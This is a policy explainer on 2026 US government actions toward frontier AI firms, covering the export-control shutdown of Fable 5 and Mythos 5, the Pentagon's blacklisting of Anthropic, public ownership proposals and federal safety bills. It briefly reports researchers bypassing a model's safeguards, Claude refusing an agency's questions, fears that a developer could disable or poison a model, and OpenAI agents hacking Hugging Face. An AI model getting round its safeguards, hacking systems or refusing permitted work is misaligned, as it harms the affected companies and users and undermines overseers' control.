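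Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury would bring to finding and fixing software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to Jewish World Review. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) explains that the final text was close to the May draft apart from the shorter review. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer called the idea that it was voluntary a fiction.

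The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 matters most to the leading companies. With open models six to nine months behind, a 90-day review could use up a third to a half of a company's lead, while a 30-day review would use up a ninth to a sixth, or less if the company did its own testing at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI backed a draft that could have taken away much of their lead. But both already released their riskiest models in stages, so they would have had to change less than a company that released its models to everyone at once.

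### From a warning to a shutdown

The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

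*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody had objected. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

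Accounts of 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

The formal order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everybody. When Amodei realised that the order would take the models offline, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*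 (2026).

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | The same organisations, with others to follow after talks with the government |

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, rejected their first fixes. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* put the list at around 100 organisations. Lutnick attached the list of permitted users to his letter, whereas in April Anthropic had chosen its partners in consultation with security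 agencies.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

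In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to important models and their safeguards, staff help in testing them, and compute for government research. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary users bore part of the burden, because the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

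### Exports that never cross a border

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, since the engineer could take the knowledge there. Whether the company needs a licence usually depends on the country, but Lutnick's order covered every country. Anthropic therefore needed permission to serve a Canadian programmer in San Francisco or to let its own foreign staff use the models.

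Lutnick imposed the controls in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had to approve the letter to Anthropic, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

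According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in two ways. The Commerce Department treated the model itself as controlled technology, and it treated use of the model over the internet as an export. When a customer abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

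Lutnick also relied on a regulation meant to keep technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that a model this good at hacking might interest those services, but knew of no earlier case in which the regulation had been the basis for a ban on all foreigners. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

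The nearest precedent was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control exports of the weights of advanced closed models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes the irony that the rule did not cover open-weight models, because nobody can contain them after publication. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. The administration has not enforced the rule since. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the rule had, restricting the use of models whose weights had not been transferred.

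The diffusion rule also limited exports of advanced chips, and AI firms' views on that depended partly on what they sold. Nvidia opposed the limits, which would have lost it foreign customers. Anthropic supported them, arguing that chips would help Chinese developers catch up. The limits would also have held back some of Anthropic's competitors and perhaps left more chips for American buyers. In June 2026 the government used the same body of law to restrict Anthropic's own sales.

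### Why the government acted

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks, and that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. If he was right, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than a large flaw in a weaker model's. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the bypass. The report did not specify what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

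The evidence in Amazon's report was weak. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic named eight other models and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, so a foreign attacker would have gained nothing from this bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others supported it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion. According to the Miami Herald, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Spencer Fane says they called the threat overstated.

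The order's terms also matched the danger poorly, because only foreigners needed a licence and an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. The shutdown removed that mismatch by cutting off everyone, including people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software and even the NSA. The order makes sense if officials wanted the models offline immediately and export law was the quickest way to do it.

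Others suspected that the administration wanted leverage over a critic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and in October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". According to Kahn, officials had also watched the growth of OpenAI's restricted-access programme less closely than Glasswing's.

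Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Amazon was also unlikely to help harm a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. Officials probably would not have lifted the controls within three weeks if they had wanted to ruin Anthropic, but they could still have wanted it to obey. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the Commerce Secretary explained in September why he now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." If a security flaw had been his only concern, he would more likely have mentioned its repair.

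OpenAI's treatment is harder to interpret. Its limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received a request before release, whereas Anthropic received an order after it. OpenAI had also just seen what might happen to a company that refused. A fairer comparison would be how the administration treated a company it liked after a similar report about a model that company had already released.

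Inexperience also helps explain the order. AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which most security experts think is impossible with current methods. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have had no tool except private orders like this one. Anthropic may have misjudged the situation too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

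Officials probably acted because of a security concern, and inexperience explains the 90-minute deadline and the rule about nationality. A grudge may also have played a part, because officials might have given a friendlier company more time. Whatever they intended, the government gained early access to future models and a standing threat to switch them off, although Congress had voted for neither.

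### Customers and allies

Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers could switch to a weaker model, though some could not do so easily. National Law Review advised companies to check for internal tools or automated systems that might send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, since an employee could unknowingly use a restricted model through them.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It said in its complaint that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. This gave Legion most of what it wanted, but it may leave nobody with a reason to challenge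 the order in court.

The order interrupted safety testing by one of America's closest allies, as the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a wake-up call. Politicians in several countries again demanded "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres that no foreign government can turn off.

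A foreign business has to weigh the risk of another shutdown against the benefit of using the best model. Suppose an American model is worth $1 million a month more to a European bank than an open-weight model on the bank's own computers. Suppose also that an 18-day shutdown would cost the bank $3 million in disruption, on top of about $600,000 in lost benefit. The open model would be the better choice only if there were at least four such shutdowns a year. With these invented figures, the bank would do best to keep using the American model and prepare a backup.

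Governments have more at stake than a bank. A ministry that depends on American AI for its hospitals or cyber defences might make concessions in an unrelated trade dispute to keep the service running, even without a threat from Washington. France and Britain would need to build their own frontier models to remove that risk entirely, and few countries can afford to. Chinese open-weight models offer a cheaper kind of independence, since China cannot switch off a copy that runs in Paris. American restrictions therefore make these models more attractive, though most supporters of export controls want the opposite.

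The order might also discourage companies from sharing information. Anthropic had told the public at launch that someone would probably find ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government. If a company expects a bug report to take its product off the market, it has less reason to let outsiders look for bugs.

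### A secret framework and a request for a law

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework promised in the June order. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House had still not released it on 12 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

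There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker what the government fears. The secrecy about procedure is harder to defend. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies that attended the meetings could plan their releases around the framework, but a start-up that wasn't invited might not know that its model was close to the threshold.

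A company can still decline to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide to the order, that declining might hurt a company's chances of winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Kessler gave companies a stronger reason to cooperate when he told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the June order. Sacks had kept compulsory licensing out of that order, but a person familiar with the events of 12 June told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

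Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It added that if officials took every company's models off the market over narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would stop. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

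Equal rules would serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as safety, because its rivals would have to meet the same standard and investors would have less reason to fear a sudden order. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was planning to sell shares to the public while still at risk of another shutdown. But a statute that let officials block releases would also constrain Anthropic permanently and leave it less room to negotiate.

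Officials have more to lose from such a statute, because without one they can act quickly against a danger that Congress did not foresee and can bargain with each company separately. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models, but said at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

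## State control and public ownership of AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its own limits on what the military could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon tried to cut the company off from much of its business. In June the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. That year politicians and AI companies also discussed giving the public shares in the industry. Some writers call all of this nationalisation, although no company changed hands.

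### How a state gains control without seizing a company

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation begins with shares, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. Kalash thinks that nationalisation, defined this way, is already under way.

The Defense Production Act allows the government to compel a company to accept a contract. The company stays in private hands and is paid, but it can no longer refuse the work. The government can instead blacklist a company, which means it stops buying from the company and may tell its contractors to stop as well. Losing the contractors' business usually does more damage. If an AI company sold $500 million of services to the Pentagon and $5 billion to firms that also held Pentagon contracts, a ban on dealing with it would threaten all $5.5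 billion.

Shares give a government control of a company only if they carry the right powers. Non-voting shares provide income but no say in decisions, while a "golden share" carries special powers, usually a veto, but may provide almost no income. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* describes how the Trump administration recently turned grants already promised to the chip-maker Intel into a stake of roughly 10 per cent, and obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as part of a deal with Japan's Nippon Steel.

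Subsidies give governments influence over AI companies because the companies come to depend on them. India's government gives domestic AI developers public money and computing time, and Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense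 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and the disagreement became public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. For example, an agency that lawfully holds scattered records on millions of people may once have lacked the staff to read them all, but AI removes that limit.

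Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack. Even without that requirement, an officer might have to guess whether a drone mission counted as autonomous warfare. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the President and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

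Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If the department had taken up that offer, the dispute would have been an ordinary failed negotiation.

### An ultimatum and a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats rest on contradictory claims, since a supplier too dangerous to use can hardly be essential, but both put pressure on Anthropic to agree because carrying out either would hurt the company.

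A compulsory order would have raised a hard legal question, because deleting two clauses from the contract might not have been enough. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If Claude had refused a military task, the government might have had to order Anthropic to retrain it, which is a much larger demand than selling an existing product. Lawfare noted that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat of an order in favour of the blacklist.

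Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that already relied on it up to six months. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close".

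Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company could have afforded to lose a $200 million agreement, but losing every customer with a defence contract was a far bigger threat.

OpenAI gained most visibly, announcing its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Yet OpenAI says its contracts also forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon therefore appears to have accepted much of what it had punished another company for demanding. Amodei evidently thought OpenAI's protections were weaker, calling them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The difference may lie in who interprets the terms. OpenAI writes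 in its published principles that companies should help inform such decisions rather than make them alone.

Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one of the 15 in a personal capacity, and industry trade associations filed another. A company may win contracts when the government blacklists a competitor, but still fear being blacklisted itself.

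### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the laws behind them define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
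| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that officials had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government backed away from that claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

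The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation, reasoning that one company's financial loss weighed less than judicial interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that when Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, it "manipulates" the product within the meaning of the law (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). In the majority's view, the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

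The majority had some evidence that the worry was practical. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Lin had given little weight to two similar incidents. In one, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

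The judges also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had reacted to a rejected contract term rather than to Anthropic's public statements. The rejected term was plainly part of the reason, but the memorandum's complaint about the press makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's criticism played no part.

The majority's reading could apply far beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. A defender of the ruling could reply that the Pentagon need worry only about companies that have rejected its terms. That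 would nearly concede Anthropic's argument for a rehearing, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises as a warning that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

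For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors may use Claude for other customers, and other agencies may buy it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic remains blocked.

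Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's technology throughout. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April, a month after the designation.

### Three proposals for public ownership

Proposals for public ownership of AI companies mostly focus on sharing profits, whereas the Pentagon sought control over how the military could use AI without asking for any of Anthropic's profits. Kalash relays reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares so that citizens benefit from AI's growth. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in that growth, including people who own no investments. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a government-run fund.

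| | OpenAI's reported 5% stake | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Sanders's tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would vote | Other shareholders would easily outvote the government, even if its shares carried ordinary votes | The fund's managers, if its shares carried votes | The federal government, which would also have board seats and could block decisions |
| Who would receive income | The government, supposedly for citizens | Citizens, through the fund | The government's fund |
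| Effect on AI development | No new limit | No new limit | The government could block a training run or a release |

None of the three would stop anyone else from training a frontier model, so they fall well short of a centralised project. Sanders's plan could still affect who enters the market. A company just below the tax's size threshold would have a strong reason to stay below it or move abroad.

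A small stake would bring each citizen very little. If an AI company paid out $20 billion a year, a 5 per cent stake would receive $1 billion, or about $3 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, and a 50 per cent stake would receive $10 billion, or about $29 each. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so a fund might have to wait years or sell shares to raise money.

Sanders's tax would change a company far more. To give the government half its shares, a company could issue as many new shares as already existed. An investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent, and the company would receive nothing for the new shares. With exactly half the votes, the government could defeat any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Its separate power to block decisions would therefore matter most on subjects that shareholders do not normally vote on, such as when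 to release a model.

### Why a company might want the government as a shareholder

A company might offer the government shares to gain public trust. Kalash points out that AI companies ask people to rely on them in schools, hospitals and courts while much of the Western public distrusts large technology firms. If citizens shared the profits, the companies could answer the charge that they only take from society.

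Giving the government a stake could also work as insurance, since giving up a few per cent of the company may cost less than an antitrust case or a hostile law. Suppose managers see a 20 per cent chance that regulators will break up their company and destroy 40 per cent of its value. The expected loss is 8 per cent of the company's value. Giving the government 5 per cent of the company would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a break-up to below about 8 per cent.

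A government stake protects the company in ways that are dangerous for everyone else. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it fines the company, delays its products or helps its competitors. It may also prefer to buy from that company, and rescue it if it fails. Kalash therefore wants a separate fund to hold any shares, with few or no votes, and wants ministries that regulate or buy AI to have no part in running it. Under this proposal, the company would get no protection from antitrust or liability law and no promise of a bailout. Those rules would remove much of what a company would hope to gain from giving the government a stake, so its willingness to accept them would be a useful test of its motives.

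Companies also have reasons to fear a state shareholder. Politicians could press for changes to what a model may say or ask for a larger stake later, and a new president might make different demands. Foreign customers, many of whom saw in June that the US government could switch off an American model, would have another reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

### The objections to public ownership

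Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" versions such as minority stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because either would have officials picking winners. To share AI's wealth or reduce its dangers, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Taxes are a good way to raise revenue because they can draw on every profitable company without making the government a partner of a few. They are less useful for controlling AI. A tax would not have settled whether the Pentagon could use Claude for surveillance, and it would not help officials who had to stop a dangerous model within hours.

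Sanders's moral argument for his plan is that AI draws on humanity's collective books, art, code and conversations, so the public should share in owning and controlling it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, replies that everyone builds on earlier work and that influence does not create ownership. This answers the general claim well, but it barely addresses the complaint of particular authors who say that a company copied their work without permission. Even so, that complaint is a more direct argument for paying those authors than for giving the state half of a company.

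Reason also doubts that officials can tell which companies will matter. In the 2010s many people wanted to regulate Facebook as a utility because they thought its dominance would last. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022, and Reason suggests that regulation might have preserved its dominance. Facebook's owner also owns Instagram and so kept many young users, which weakens the example. But it still shows that a stake in today's leading AI companies could give the government a reason to keep them in the lead.

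David Sacks fears that the largest laboratories would capture a licensing agency. That concern would be stronger if the government owned shares in the laboratories it regulated. It applies less to the broad taxes Thierer discusses, because they give no company a special benefit.

### Who receives the profits and who commands the systems

The events of 2026 suggest that ownership and control of AI are separate questions, though Sanders treats them as one when he asks who will "own and control" its future. The government owned no part of Anthropic when it threatened billions of dollars of the company's revenue in February, or when it forced two models offline in June. If every American had owned non-voting shares in Anthropic, those shares would have given them no say in either dispute.

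The arguments for sharing profits and for public command also depend on different facts. If AI makes a few investors enormously rich while other people lose their jobs, that is a reason to share the income, even if the technology is safe. Elected officials have a reason to command AI that can overpower an army, whether or not it is profitable. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project relied on this second argument.

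Hegseth made a similar appeal to democracy when he said that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. He and Sanders want very different things, but both would give more power to whoever runs the federal government. Under Sanders's plan, officials who demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance would also have had votes and board seats in the company. People who support public ownership because they want safer AI might distrust the administration that casts those votes.

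Congress could regulate the two uses Anthropic refused without the government buying any shares. It could forbid mass surveillance with AI or set conditions for autonomous weapons, and the limits would bind every supplier and every president until Congress changed them. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Such laws would make the phrase "all lawful uses" much less alarming, because they would define more fully what is lawful.

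## The federal bills of 2026 and the firms that would be covered

Members of Congress proposed at least half a dozen laws on advanced AI in 2026, but none had passed by early December. Pressure to pass one had grown over the summer, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and Dario Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

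Some of the proposed rules might do that, but others would suit the companies fairly well. The table compares four proposals that would let the government stop a model. Anthropic drafted one itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third, and Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, outlined the fourth.

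| | Whom it covers | Who could block a model | On what evidence | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of the most powerful models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | Overrides some safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides similar safety rules |
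| Senate negotiators' bill | Developers of the most advanced models | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled | Overrides some safety rules |
| Jayapal's charter | Every "AI company", a term it does not define | Federal officials, before release | Failure to show safety in government tests | Allows stricter state rules |

### Which companies would have to comply

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have placed duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so the two representatives split it up. Eleven bills on subjects such as research cleared the House Science Committee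 in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework the same month. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds up revenue and spending over three years instead. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish information about its models and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with the plan. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent,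 would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

The next table applies these thresholds to three invented companies, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Revenue and AI spending per year | Anthropic's framework | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million and $400 million | Exempt | Exempt | Safety plan and yearly audit |
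| $2 billion and $2 billion | All duties | Covered | Safety plan and yearly audit |
| $20 billion and $15 billion | All duties | Covered | Continual outside assessment as well |

Anthropic's thresholds exempt the start-up, which a company trying to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to do. But they give the $2 billion challenger the same duties as a leader with ten times its revenue, so any fixed cost would take up ten times as large a share of the challenger's revenue. Compared with Anthropic's thresholds, the FRONTIER Act is harder on the start-up and easier on the challenger, which is more likely than the start-up to take customers from Anthropic.

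Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^25 operations in a little over two years, and the Act would not cover that developer. Anthropic's limit is ten times lower, and the company suggests eventually measuring what models can do rather than the computing used to train them.

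### What Anthropic's proposals would cost Anthropic

Under the June framework, Anthropic would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would have to publish a risk report every six months and report critical incidents to the government within 15 days. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to Anthropic's most capable models, and could publish its disagreements. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

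The risk reports would also have to cover any model the developer uses only internally that is substantially riskier than the ones it sells. This would be a burden for a company whose staff have made heavy use of an unreleased model, but it would address a danger that gated release does not.

Other parts of the framework would help Anthropic. As with SB 53, Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require, so it would pay less to comply than a rival starting from nothing. The framework would also create channels for covered developers to report distillation to the government and to one another, which would benefit sellers of closed models most. A start-up below the thresholds would not have access to these channels, even if someone were copying its model.

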